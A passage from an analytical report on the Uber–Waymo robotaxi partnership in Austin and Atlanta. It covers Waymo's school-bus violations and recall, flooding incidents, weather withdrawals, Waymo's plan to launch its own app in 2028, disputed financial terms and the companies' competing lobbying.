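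Even this comparison could be biased. Drivers may leave the neighbourhoods with Waymos and push down earnings in the ones without them, which would hide part of the effect. Waymo may also choose to expand where demand is already growing. Uber could avoid the second problem by switching Waymo offers off in randomly chosen neighbourhoods for a few hours at a time, but the results wouldn't show how drivers adjust over months.

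Atlanta is in one respect a better place for such a study than Austin, where Tesla has also run robotaxis since June 2025. Axios reported in February 2026 that Tesla and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, were still mostly testing, including in Atlanta. But the summer of 2026 would be a bad period to study because Atlanta hosted World Cup matches. Uber said more than 8 million tourists took rides across the tournament's host cities, so demand may have been unusually high in July and then dropped just before the union spoke to the council.

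Uber already has most of the records for this study. The union could start smaller by collecting full weekly earnings statements, going back to early 2025, from a random sample of members instead of using screenshots that members choose to share. The data reporting it demands would help most if it covered drivers' hours and earnings as well as robotaxi trips. The city may not be able to require such reporting on its own, since Georgia law broadly permits autonomous vehicles and some of the union's proposals would need the state to act.

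## School buses, flooded roads and bad weather

Under the agreement, Waymo was responsible for driving safely. Uber sold the rides but couldn't change how the cars drove. Waymo's low crash rate in Austin suggests that its cars mostly drove safely, but they repeatedly passed stopped school buses in both cities, and in May 2026 at least one got stuck in floodwater in Atlanta.

### How the school-bus violations came to light

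Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its red lights and stay stopped while children get on or off. The bus also swings out a stop arm, a hinged sign on the driver's side.

The first case to attract federal attention happened in Atlanta. In September 2025 a local station, WXIA-TV, aired video of a Waymo driving around a school bus (Michigan Public, 2025). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and can order recalls, wrote that the car came out of a side street to the right of the bus, crossed in front of it near children who were getting off, and turned left past the stop arm on the other side (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). On 17 October NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, covering an estimated 2,000 vehicles (NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*,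 2025).

The Atlanta case prompted the Austin Independent School District to check its own buses. The bus drivers hadn't reported any problem with Waymos. The district's police found the violations in video from the buses' cameras, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

On 20 November the district's lawyers sent Waymo a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). They counted 19 violations since the school year began in August, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a Waymo passed the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Those hours add up to more than eight a day and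 include both rush hours.

### The fault and the recall

Waymo explained the cause in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The Waymo Driver tries not to block priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the Waymo Driver predicted what other road users would do. With the new software, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to make way.

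This fits the account of Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport. He told School Transportation News that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, but that some didn't stop at all.

In the first event that Waymo traced to the fault, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then kept driving. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send a correction without waiting for the next regular release, and the cars received it between 5 and 17 November.

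The district complained that the correction didn't work. It counted five more violations after Waymo assured it on 5 November that software updates were in place. These are weak evidence that the correction failed, because all five could have involved the old software. The district's videos of the 19 violations run only to 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and Waymo was still updating cars then. The five violations are good evidence, though, that Waymo reassured the district too soon.

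A violation on 1 December is harder to dismiss, because every car had the new software by then. The district's police chief, quoted in Fox Business's *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school buses in Texas*, said the bus had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute when the Waymo passed it.

The head of NHTSA's defects office also emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving during school hours, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to conduct a recall, and the company filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. The recall put the defect and the remedy on record with the regulator but took no cars off the road, since Waymo had already updated them all.

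Waymo refused to suspend service at school hours. It said the update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November. The district had counted 19 violations over a longer period that began before most cars had the faulty release, so some of the other seven may have had a different cause. Waymo's recall report doesn't mention the Atlanta video.

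### The wrong answer from Michigan

The best-documented violation happened after the recall and had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB investigates accidents and recommends improvements but can't order a recall.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped for it, as the law requires. Three cars with human drivers then passed the bus. The Waymo sent a remote assistant, a person who advises the car from a distance, the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth human-driven car passed before the assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind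 it followed.

Six vehicles broke the law, five of them with human drivers. The Waymo was the only one the NTSB described as stopping first, and it might have stayed there if Waymo's employee had answered correctly. The November software update couldn't have prevented this mistake. Waymo could reduce the risk by requiring a second person to agree before a car passes a bus, though traffic behind the car would sometimes wait longer.

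The district reported another violation two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route. It had counted 23 violations by the time the NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, according to Education Week (2026). Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025 and had also asked Waymo not to offer rides during school hours.

Later reports give several other totals, partly because they cover different periods.

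| Count | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Citations that Waymo linked to the software fault | 25 September to 14 November 2025 |
| 19 | Violations recorded by Austin's school district | 19 August to 14 November 2025 |
| 23 | Violations recorded by Austin's school district | August 2025 to January 2026 |
| 9 | Violations recorded by Atlanta's schools | May 2025 to January 2026 |
| 6 | Violations recorded by Atlanta's schools, in a November 2026 news report | Not given |
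| 8 | Austin citations in NHTSA's November 2026 summary | Not given |

Reports from November 2026 still use the figure of 19 for Austin, although it was a year old by then.

### Whether the correction worked

The update appears to have helped, based on the district's counts. The district recorded about 1.5 violations a week before the update and four more by 23 January, or about 0.6 a week over roughly seven weeks of school, excluding holidays. At the earlier rate, there would have been about ten, and the chance of four or fewer would have been about 3%. The rate fell even though the fleet was growing that winter. However, the district may not have finished reviewing its January video, so the real improvement could be smaller.

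On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall fixed the problem. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, and NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

This doesn't necessarily contradict the district's figures. The faulty release was on most cars for only about two months, while the period after the update is much longer. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next seven months of school, when Waymo had twice as many cars. Most incidents would have come after the update, but the monthly rate per car would have fallen by nearly four-fifths. NHTSA withheld its total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted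 Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders can't do this calculation with the real numbers.

A lower rate also may not satisfy NHTSA, because the cars have to stop for every bus and the agency wants to know what caused the later violations. If more of those violations resemble the one on East Oltorf Street, Waymo may need to change how its remote assistants work as well as its software.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging if true, but schools were closed for much of the summer, and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation.

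### Waymo and human drivers around school buses

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January 2026 that none of the violations had caused a collision and that the company's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Philip Koopman, a researcher on the safety of self-driving cars, disagreed in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, calling Waymo's performance "shockingly bad compared to human drivers" based on the data he could find.

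Hafezizadeh said all drivers in the Austin district now make a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, or about 40 per school day. Waymo's 23 took place over roughly 90 school days, so as a rough estimate they were one in 150 of the total for that period. Waymo's rate of illegal passing would match the average driver's if its cars made up the same share of the vehicles that meet a stopped bus.

They probably made up far fewer. Suppose 500,000 cars use the district's streets, and each Waymo meets as many buses as six ordinary cars because it drives so much more. Two hundred Waymos would then account for about one in 400 encounters, and they would be passing buses illegally two or three times as often as the average driver. Waymo had four violations in about seven weeks after the update, which would put its rate close to average.

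Both assumptions are guesses, but the result somewhat supports Koopman's view of autumn 2025. It does not support Waymo's claim that it was clearly better than human drivers afterwards. Comparing Waymo with drivers who pass stopped buses also sets a low standard.

Waymo should be able to produce a much better estimate than this one. In December 2025 NHTSA asked it how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus, the number needed to calculate a proper rate. NHTSA can fine a company up to $27,874 a day for failing to answer such questions. In May 2026 NHTSA told Waymo that it needed more data, according to CSBN News (2026), citing TechCrunch. Waymo doesn't appear to have published the number of encounters.

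The local fines are much smaller. At $300 each, 23 tickets would cost Waymo $6,900, less than keeping even a few cars off the road during school hours. The federal investigations and bad publicity gave the company a much stronger reason to fix the problem.

As of December 2026, NHTSA has not concluded from its query that the recall failed. The agency closed its original evaluation when it opened the query. The query could lead to a new or wider recall. The NTSB is also still investigating the Austin cases. NHTSA is separately investigating a Waymo that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January.

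### What Uber knew and what it could do

Uber contacted Waymo in December 2025 about the school buses in Austin, according to Vimal's summary of the Financial Times report. Press summaries don't include what Uber asked for. Uber could have asked for an explanation, notice of future incidents or a suspension during school hours, which would have placed very different demands on Waymo.

Uber later complained that Waymo wasn't forthcoming about safety incidents. It said it had learned about the school bus incidents from the media instead of through the companies' reporting channels, The Next Web reported, citing Bloomberg.

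The complaint is plausible because Uber had few other ways to learn of the violations. The district mails citations to a car's registered owner, which is Waymo, and the videos came from the district's cameras. A passenger might have told Uber about a violation, but the car on East Oltorf Street had no passengers. Waymo found the 22 September event through its own monitoring and had identified the software fault by the end of October.

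Still, Uber had reason to start asking Waymo questions before December. The Atlanta video had aired on television in September, NHTSA had opened its evaluation in October, and Uber was the only company selling Waymo rides in Atlanta. Uber's complaint is much stronger if it asked Waymo about the video at the time and got no useful answer, but neither company has released that correspondence.

Waymo doesn't seem to have publicly answered the complaint about disclosure. In its reply to the Financial Times, Waymo praised a "collaborative AV ecosystem" and rider choice. Its statements about the school buses cover safety but not whether it told Uber promptly.

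The safety guidelines that Uber (2025) applies to robotaxis on its app are of little use unless it hears about violations and can act on them. Since riders get their Waymos through its app, Uber could probably have stopped offering them during the hours the district named and sent human drivers instead, but it doesn't appear to have tried this. A hybrid network makes this easier than it would be on Waymo's own app, where riders would have no car at all. For this to work, the empty cars would also have had to stay parked or in their depots, and the contract may not have let Uber idle Waymo's fleet.

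The NTSB named the school district and Waymo as parties to its investigation, but not Uber. Leaving Uber out makes sense because the investigation concerns driving and remote assistance, but it is also the inquiry most likely to explain what went wrong with cars Uber was offering its customers.

### Cars in floodwater

The first flooding cases happened in San Antonio, a Texas city where Waymo operates without Uber. On 4 April 2026, an empty Waymo had to be pulled out of high water, according to Traffic Technology Today. On 20 April, another empty car reached a flooded part of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected the water and slowed but kept going, and the flood swept it into a creek.

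Waymo decided on a recall four days later. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), submitted on 6 May, describes a defect that could cause a car on a faster road to slow for dangerous floodwater without stopping. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, including those in Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo kept most of the recalled cars in service, although UPI (2026) wrote that it was recalling them "from roads". As a temporary remedy, it used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. It had not yet changed how the software responds to water and was still developing the permanent remedy.

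About two weeks after that filing, a sudden storm flooded parts of Atlanta. An empty Waymo got stuck in the water, and Waymo suspended its service in the city. In a statement, the company said the car "encountered a flooded road and stopped" (Quartz, 2026). The storm also submerged several vehicles on the Downtown Connector, a major Atlanta freeway (FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*).

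A passenger, whom The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) identified as Knudsen, said her Waymo got stuck in a flooded church car park while trying to pull over for safety. A customer service agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later, she said, it drove onto a flooded road near Morehouse College at normal speed, then jerked and stopped for five to ten minutes.

If she is right about the speed, the car did worse than the one in San Antonio, which slowed down. The Waymo Driver may have failed to detect the water. If so, the permanent remedy would have to improve detection as well as make the car stop. But this is one passenger's account, and a frightened passenger could misjudge the speed. Waymo's recordings would show how fast the car was going and what it had detected.

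Waymo said the flooding in Atlanta began before the National Weather Service had issued any flash-flood alert. The company uses those alerts, along with other information, to decide when to restrict its cars. This explains why the temporary remedy failed. Its main weakness is that a forecast can't protect a car from a flood nobody predicted. Waymo didn't answer when the newspaper asked how its cars would respond to a flood from a burst water main, which no weather alert would cover.

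NHTSA said it was in touch with Waymo about what happened in Atlanta and would act if necessary. According to The Next Web's summary, Uber's later complaints included cars driving into flooded roads "despite a software recall". What happened in Atlanta supports that complaint, though the recall had not yet delivered a permanent software fix. The cars swept away or pulled from the water in April were in San Antonio, so no Uber riders were at risk in them.

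### Why the cars disappear in bad weather

Uber also complained about the "sudden unavailability" of Waymo cars in bad weather, according to Reuters' *Waymo explores ending Uber partnership, Financial Times reports* (2026). This complaint conflicts with the one about flooding, because Waymo's temporary remedy was to keep cars away from possible floods. Until the cars can reliably recognise dangerous water and stop, having fewer of them in floods will mean limiting service in some storms.

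Waymo has a strong safety reason for withdrawing its cars, because a car that enters deep water can lose control and a passenger may not be able to get out safely. Waymo loses some fares each time it does this, but a serious accident could injure someone and put the whole service at risk.

The withdrawals are still difficult for Uber because, as CleanTechnica points out, people often want more rides in the rain. Human drivers have to replace the Waymos and take the extra requests. If Waymos normally provide a share *s* of rides and demand rises by a fraction *d*, the human drivers' workload becomes (1 + *d*)/(1 − *s*) times what it was.

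The table assumes that demand rises by 20%. In the middle column, the Waymos keep working and make their usual number of trips.

| Waymo's normal share of rides | Extra trips for human drivers if the Waymos stay | Extra trips if the Waymos leave |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 26% |
| 15% | 24% | 41% |
| 30% | 29% | 71% |

The withdrawal makes little difference at a 5% share, but at 15%, which is plausible in the middle of Atlanta, human drivers would have to make 41% more trips while rain slowed traffic. Uber can raise fares to attract more drivers, but drivers need time to respond, and meanwhile riders wait longer and pay more. The problem grows as Waymo's fleet grows, and Uber's decision to recruit fewer human drivers in both cities could make it worse.

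Human drivers usually decide one by one to go home in a storm, but Waymo can withdraw a whole fleet at once, so advance warning matters. With an hour's notice, Uber could offer drivers extra pay before the Waymos left. Otherwise, it might not know how many drivers it needs until riders are already waiting.

Riders are still better off with a hybrid network when robotaxis are withdrawn. When Waymo paused service in San Antonio in late April, people there couldn't use its app to get a human driver. The pause was still in force in late May, according to Claims Journal (2026). In Atlanta, Uber could keep offering human drivers when Waymo stopped, although those drivers faced the same flooded roads.

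The companies could reduce the disruption without exposing the cars to more risk. Waymo could share its weather forecasts and tell Uber as soon as a withdrawal looked likely, even if the withdrawal later proved unnecessary. It could also close only the areas most likely to flood, when it was confident that the rest of the service area was safe. Neither measure would have given Uber much warning in Atlanta that May, when the water rose before Waymo received an official alert.

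## Waymo's notice and the reasons for it

On 24 July 2026, Uber confirmed that Waymo planned to open its own app in Austin and Atlanta. The same day, the Financial Times reported that Waymo had discussed leaving Uber altogether. These are separate decisions, though many later articles treated them as one, and the evidence for the first is much stronger.

### What Uber confirmed and what the Financial Times reported

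An Uber spokesperson said Waymo had given notice that it would start its own service in January 2028 "alongside their existing deployment with Uber", according to Transport Topics. Uber expects the current fleet to stay on its app until at least May 2028, when the contract ends.

Waymo is ending exclusivity in January 2028, which Vimal says is the earliest date the contract allows. The exclusive service will have lasted about 34 months in Austin and 30 in Atlanta. Neither company has said when Waymo sent the notice or how much warning the contract required, but Uber had at least 17 months' warning.

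The Financial Times, citing unnamed people, reported internal conversations at Waymo about ending the partnership. Reuters could not verify the report. It is plausible, since any company with a contract about to expire will discuss whether to renew it, but for the same reason it is weak evidence of what Waymo will decide.

| Claim | Who made it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo will sell rides through its own app from January 2028 | Uber in July 2026, Waymo's co-chief executive in November | Both companies say so |
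| The current cars will stay on Uber's app until at least May 2028 | Uber | On the record |
| Uber can then offer other robotaxis in the two cities | Uber | On the record |
| Waymo has discussed leaving Uber entirely | Unnamed people | Waymo hasn't ruled out leaving |
| The financial terms are "unsustainable" | Uber, according to the Financial Times | No published figures |

Neither company appears to have changed these dates since. In November, Uber again said it would host Waymo's cars as long as the two had an agreement.

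The January start gives Waymo about four months to see how many people book directly before it has to decide what happens after May. Waymo has little reason to keep giving Uber part of the fare if those customers keep its cars busy, but Uber's requests may be worth paying for if the cars are often idle.

A long notice period could also harm the existing service. If new chargers at a depot took four years to pay for themselves, Uber would have little reason to install them in late 2026 unless it expected to keep the depot work after May 2028 or could use the chargers for another company's robotaxis. Waymo might prefer to send new cars to cities where it already has its own customers. There is no public evidence that either company has held back in this way, and Waymo would need more cars in Austin and Atlanta anyway to open its own app there.

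### Waymo's case

Tekedra Mawakana gave Waymo's reasons on *The Circuit*, Emily Chang's interview programme for Bloomberg. According to the Bloomberg passage on Slashdot, she said Waymo worked with partners in the early days because it lacked scale, and that this was "a little bit of a crapshoot" for riders. She said it was important for Waymo to have "that relationship with the rider". She also called learning from and partnering with Uber an important part of Waymo's "journey".

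Mawakana mentioned growing demand for one consistent app, especially from people who already use Waymo in San Francisco and other cities. This argument has become stronger as Waymo has grown. By November 2026, the company was operating in 14 cities, but the Waymo app didn't work for regular customers visiting Austin or Atlanta.

The evidence that local riders want the change is weaker. EconoTimes reports that Waymo received feedback from customers in Austin and Atlanta, but Waymo hasn't published how many people it heard from or what they asked for. People who write to Waymo about Uber are probably keener on driverless cars than the average rider. Still, the Atlanta riders who repeatedly cancel human drivers clearly want a way to book a Waymo.

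Riders using Waymo's own app would know that any car they got would be a Waymo, but they might not get one. Suppose 100 people in Midtown Atlanta want to go home at the same time and there are Waymos for only 15 of them. On Uber's app, most of the 100 can leave fairly soon, 15 of them in a Waymo. On a Waymo app, 15 can leave, and the other 85 have to wait or open Uber. Some riders would prefer the Waymo app because they could see how long the wait was and decide whether to accept it, although only more cars could shorten it.

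A filter in Uber's app could have given riders the same choice without ending exclusivity, but Waymo didn't want one, according to Uber's account in Ubergizmo. That would have been reasonable in 2025. With only about 100 cars in a city, riders who insisted on a Waymo would often have waited a long time and might have blamed Waymo. The cars may also stay busier if Uber can offer them to any nearby rider willing to accept one. But if Uber's account is right, the "crapshoot" is a weak reason for leaving.

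Waymo's wish for a direct relationship with riders is a better reason, because even with a filter, Uber would have held the riders' accounts and the records of unmet requests.

Waymo also needs a partner less than it did in 2024. In February 2026 it raised $16 billion at a $126 billion valuation, according to Vimal, so it can afford to find its own customers. It hasn't announced a new city with Uber since the Atlanta launch in June 2025, and over the following year it opened in six more cities on its own app.

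This history suggests that Waymo would have wanted its own app in Austin and Atlanta even if the partnership had gone well. It had chosen to expand without Uber before the cul-de-sac incident. The complaints about dirty cars and routing probably made the decision easier, but they don't explain why Waymo entered so many other cities by itself.

### Uber's case

Uber's argument is still the one Khosrowshahi made in 2024, that human drivers can cover peak demand while the robotaxis stay busy all day. He repeated it to investors in February 2026 and said that fleets made up only of robotaxis would struggle to reach high utilisation at scale. Molla, in *Uber has some autonomous ride-hailing lessons for Tesla*, pointed out that Khosrowshahi was promoting his own business, but also cited an analysis of California state data by The Driverless Digest that gives him some support. It found that Waymo's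 cars there drove roughly 30% of their miles while waiting between trips, although their idle time had been falling.

Those are mostly trips that Waymo sells itself, so 30% is a useful benchmark. If Waymos on Uber's app in Austin drove only 15% of their miles between trips, Uber would have good evidence that its customers keep the cars busier. Uber could calculate the actual share but hasn't published it.

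Even if Uber is right about utilisation, that doesn't justify exclusivity. The table below shows a hypothetical fleet of 100 Waymos that can each make two trips an hour, on the assumption that nobody uses both apps.

| Hypothetical hour | Requests on Waymo's app | Suitable requests on Uber's app | Trips with Waymo's app alone | Trips with Uber's app alone | Trips with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
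| Quiet hour | 80 | 150 | 80 | 150 | 200 |
| Busy hour | 250 | 600 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 330 | 750 | 280 | 350 | 400 |

Uber's app alone produces 25% more trips than Waymo's app alone, all of them in the quiet hour. Using both produces more trips than either alone. Khosrowshahi's argument is therefore a good reason for Waymo to stay on Uber's app, but not for selling rides only there.

The companies would still disagree about who gets the cars at busy times, when Waymo could fill every car with its own customers and keep the whole fare. Waymo would want to send Uber only the cars it couldn't use, which would leave Uber with plenty of Waymos on a Tuesday morning and hardly any on a Saturday night.

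They would also get the benefit only if the same cars served both apps. Uber's statement that the "current fleet" will stay on its platform suggests that Waymo may bring in separate cars for its own app, at least until May 2028. In that case, one fleet could be idle while riders on the other app waited.

Uber's executives had been criticizing robotaxi-only companies well before the notice became public. In April 2026, Praveen Neppalli, Uber's chief technology officer, posted a video of a Waymo in San Francisco overtaking a bus in the wrong lane and trying to squeeze between the bus and his vehicle. He wrote that he was a "big fan of AVs" but that perception was not the same as judgment. In May, Business Insider reported that Uber executives were describing robotaxi-only companies as less reliable and harder to scale than a hybrid network.

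Companies rarely criticise in public a product they sell exclusively, and the Waymo Driver that Uber criticised was carrying Uber's own customers in Austin and Atlanta. One video of a bad manoeuvre is weak evidence compared with the system's crash record in Austin. Uber's point about reliability is stronger, because human drivers kept its service running when Waymo withdrew its cars in storms.

### The financial terms

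The companies haven't published how they divide the fare. Uber might owe Waymo a share of each fare, a fixed sum per trip, a payment for each car or some combination. It is also unclear who pays for insurance, electricity and miles driven without passengers, and whether Waymo pays Uber separately for the depot work.

Uber's complaint about "unsustainable financial terms" is therefore hard to judge, because its meaning depends on the contract. Riders pay the same for a Waymo as for a human driver. If Uber owed Waymo a fixed $12 per trip, for example, it would keep $8 of a $20 fare but lose $2 on a $10 one, before its own costs. Cars that couldn't leave central Austin would make many short, cheap trips, so Uber could lose money even if the fleet were busy.

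Another possibility is that the fleets were too small. According to Vimal, Uber complained that its deployment of Waymos had been limited. If a depot cost $6,000 a day to rent and staff, that would be $3 a trip for a fleet making 2,000 trips a day and $1 a trip for one making 6,000. A larger fleet would need more workers, so the saving would be smaller than this. But an arrangement that loses money with 100 cars might break even with 500, and Waymo decides how many cars to supply.

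Waymo may not like the terms either, since its own app would give it more control over prices, as eWeek's *Uber and Waymo Push Competing Visions for Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026) notes.

Uber's complaint about the terms reads more like a negotiating position than a reason to stop, since Uber also says it wants to keep offering Waymos for as long as Waymo agrees. If the terms were unsustainable, Uber should be glad to see them expire. It probably hopes for better ones, or considers the Waymos worth having at a loss because they attract riders. Khosrowshahi told investors in February that Uber's growth in the two cities had "significantly accelerated", through both new customers and more trips by existing ones.

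### The dispute over state laws

Uber and Waymo were lobbying against each other elsewhere while they worked together in Texas and Georgia. Uber wants laws that favour hybrid networks, and Waymo wants to be free to run its own service.

The strongest example is in New Jersey, where an Uber lobbyist circulated draft language that would require human drivers to complete 85% of rides for three years on any platform offering robotaxis, according to documents obtained by Wired. eWeek reported that the language wasn't in the pending bill as of mid-July, and in September *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union* (Sellers, 2026) still described it as a proposal.

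An 85% rule would hardly affect Uber, because nearly all its rides already have human drivers. Waymo would have to arrange 85 human-driven rides for every 15 in its own cars. It has no human drivers, so in practice it could enter the state only through a company that does, such as Uber or Lyft. Popa (2026), in *Uber lobbies to force robotaxis onto its app*, called this a gate that every rival would have to pass through.

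In Washington, DC, Uber opposed a bill that would let robotaxis operate without a safety driver, Popa reports. Waymo was developing two service centres there and said it could hire hundreds of workers if the city allowed a commercial service. The city council held a hearing on 13 July and didn't expect to vote before the autumn.

Uber denied that it was "anti-AV or seeking to slow AV deployment" and said hybrid networks would bring the technology to consumers sooner. It had explained its reasoning in a policy paper that May, which accepted that robotaxis would displace some drivers and called for a long transition, according to Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push* (2026). Bills to allow robotaxis had stalled in at least eight states, and Harry Hartfield, who directs Uber's autonomous vehicle policy, argued that Chicago, Boston and New York would never allow robotaxis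 unless companies dealt with the hard questions. He may well be right that worried legislators would accept a gradual introduction more readily.

But a state could phase in robotaxis without requiring each platform to employ human drivers. It could cap the number of cars and raise the cap each year, or charge a fee on each ride to help drivers who lose work, as the Atlanta drivers' union proposed. Either would slow the change for drivers without deciding which app sells the ride. According to Sellers, Waymo replied that hybrid rules are unnecessary because it already operates alongside human-driven services in several cities. This is true for riders, who can keep two apps on their phones, but it doesn't address the worry about drivers' jobs.

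Uber's denial is also hard to reconcile with a statement by one of its allies, Manny Pastreich, president of the service workers' union 32BJ SEIU in New York. He told the Financial Times that pressure from Uber and organised labour had helped delay the next stages of the rollout. Although Pastreich had reason to exaggerate his influence, he had no reason to invent a delay that would embarrass Uber.

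Waymo has also sought rules that would suit it. It supports high permit fees for new robotaxi operators, according to a Chinese summary of the Financial Times report, IT之家's *Waymo计划独立进入两地Robotaxi市场，放弃与Uber合作* (2026). Such fees would be a much heavier burden for a start-up with twenty cars than for a company with thousands. Several of Uber's robotaxi partners are much closer in size to the start-up.

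The companies' lobbying spending is a poor measure of this dispute. *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* (Jefferson, 2026) counts their combined spending on lobbying New York state officials in the first half of 2026. But $12.7 million of that came from an Uber-backed group campaigning to change car insurance, which leaves a little over $2 million for everything else, including robotaxis.

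None of these proposals would apply in Austin or Atlanta, but they matter there because Waymo would be relying on Uber for customers while Uber was trying to keep Waymo's app out of other places. One of the Financial Times's sources said the two were "pursuing diverging objectives". The lobbying probably didn't cause the notice by itself, since Waymo had stopped adding cities with Uber a year before the New Jersey documents became public.

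### Nashville as the model

Waymo plans at first to offer direct bookings in Austin and Atlanta alongside Uber, the way it works with Lyft in Nashville, according to Vimal. In Nashville, Waymo has its own app and Lyft's subsidiary Flexdrive looks after the cars, which Lyft calls "end-to-end fleet management", according to techyes' *Waymo robotaxi nashville lyft 2026*.

| | Austin and Atlanta in December 2026 | Austin and Atlanta, January to May 2028 | Nashville |
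|---|---|---|---|
| Apps that sell Waymo rides | Uber | Waymo and Uber | Waymo and Lyft |
| Care of the cars | Uber, through Avomo | Uber, through Avomo, for the current fleet; unclear for any new cars | Lyft, through Flexdrive |
| Other robotaxis on the partner's app | None, under the agreement | Uber may add them | Unclear |

When a rider in Nashville books through Waymo, Lyft's Flexdrive still has to clean and charge the car. Lyft is presumably paid for this, although the companies haven't published the terms. Waymo gets a depot operator without giving up its customers. If riders prefer Waymo's app, Lyft could lose most of its ride sales in Nashville and still have a business looking after the fleet.

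The model may be harder to introduce in Austin and Atlanta, because Uber took on the depots as part of a deal that made it the only seller of Waymo rides. Once Waymo sells its own rides, Uber might reasonably ask for more money to look after the cars, or use the space for another company's robotaxis. Waymo could then hire one of the fleet operators it uses elsewhere. Frank McCleary, a partner at the consultancy Arthur D. Little, told Smart Cities Dive that there might be "a new marriage between Waymo and Lyft".

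Lyft has reason to be careful about that. Its customers could briefly hail Waymos in Phoenix in 2019, before Waymo chose Uber as its partner. In November 2025 David Risher, Lyft's chief executive, called Lyft's deal with Waymo a "situationship", a romance without commitment. The Next Web took him to be acknowledging that Waymo has the advantage over any partner, because it controls the cars, the software and a growing share of the contact with riders.

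### Uber's other robotaxis and its shares

Uber hasn't said which of Waymo's rivals it would add in Austin and Atlanta once exclusivity ends. Avride is an obvious candidate for Austin because it already carries Uber's customers in Dallas.

Uber has ordered far more robotaxis than it has on the road. It plans to buy up to 20,000 Lucid cars with self-driving equipment and has ordered 10,000 robotaxis from Rivian, with an option on 40,000 more, according to Smart Cities Dive. The Rivians are due to enter service in 2028, the year Waymo's exclusivity ends. Electrek reported that Uber would use the Lucids, with technology from the start-up Nuro, in San Francisco by late 2026.

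If all these cars arrived, Uber would have up to 70,000, compared with the 20,000 that Waymo plans for the end of 2027. But an order for cars doesn't show that they can drive themselves safely. The Next Web wrote in July that none of Uber's other partners was anywhere near Waymo's scale. In January 2028, Uber will be free to add Waymo's rivals in Austin, but how much that helps Uber will depend on which of them are ready.

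Investors seem to have doubted that they would be. Uber's shares fell as much as 4.9% on 24 July and closed down 4.3% at $65.94, according to Internet Info Agency's *Waymo to End Uber Self-Driving Partnership, Go Solo from 2028* (2026). It was their lowest close in more than a year. Alphabet's shares rose by less than 1%.

Uber's shares fell by about $3, and with roughly two billion shares, the company lost about $6 billion in market value in a day. The Waymos in Austin and Atlanta can't have been worth nearly that much to Uber, since they provided only a tiny fraction of its trips and Uber had complained about the terms. Investors were more likely worried about what would happen elsewhere if the leading robotaxi company no longer needed Uber to find customers. Transport Topics reported that the shares had fallen after almost every announcement of a new Waymo city without Uber, and were down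 almost 20% since the start of the year.

Khosrowshahi had tried to calm this fear in February. He said Uber's 20 largest cities accounted for only 30% of its US gross bookings, the total that customers pay, and 25% of its US profits. Robotaxis usually start in big cities, so most of Uber's American business would be safe for some time even if Waymo succeeded in all 20. But a quarter of the profits is still a lot to put at risk, and the figures are from early 2026, when Waymo had not yet reached most of those thousands of smaller places.
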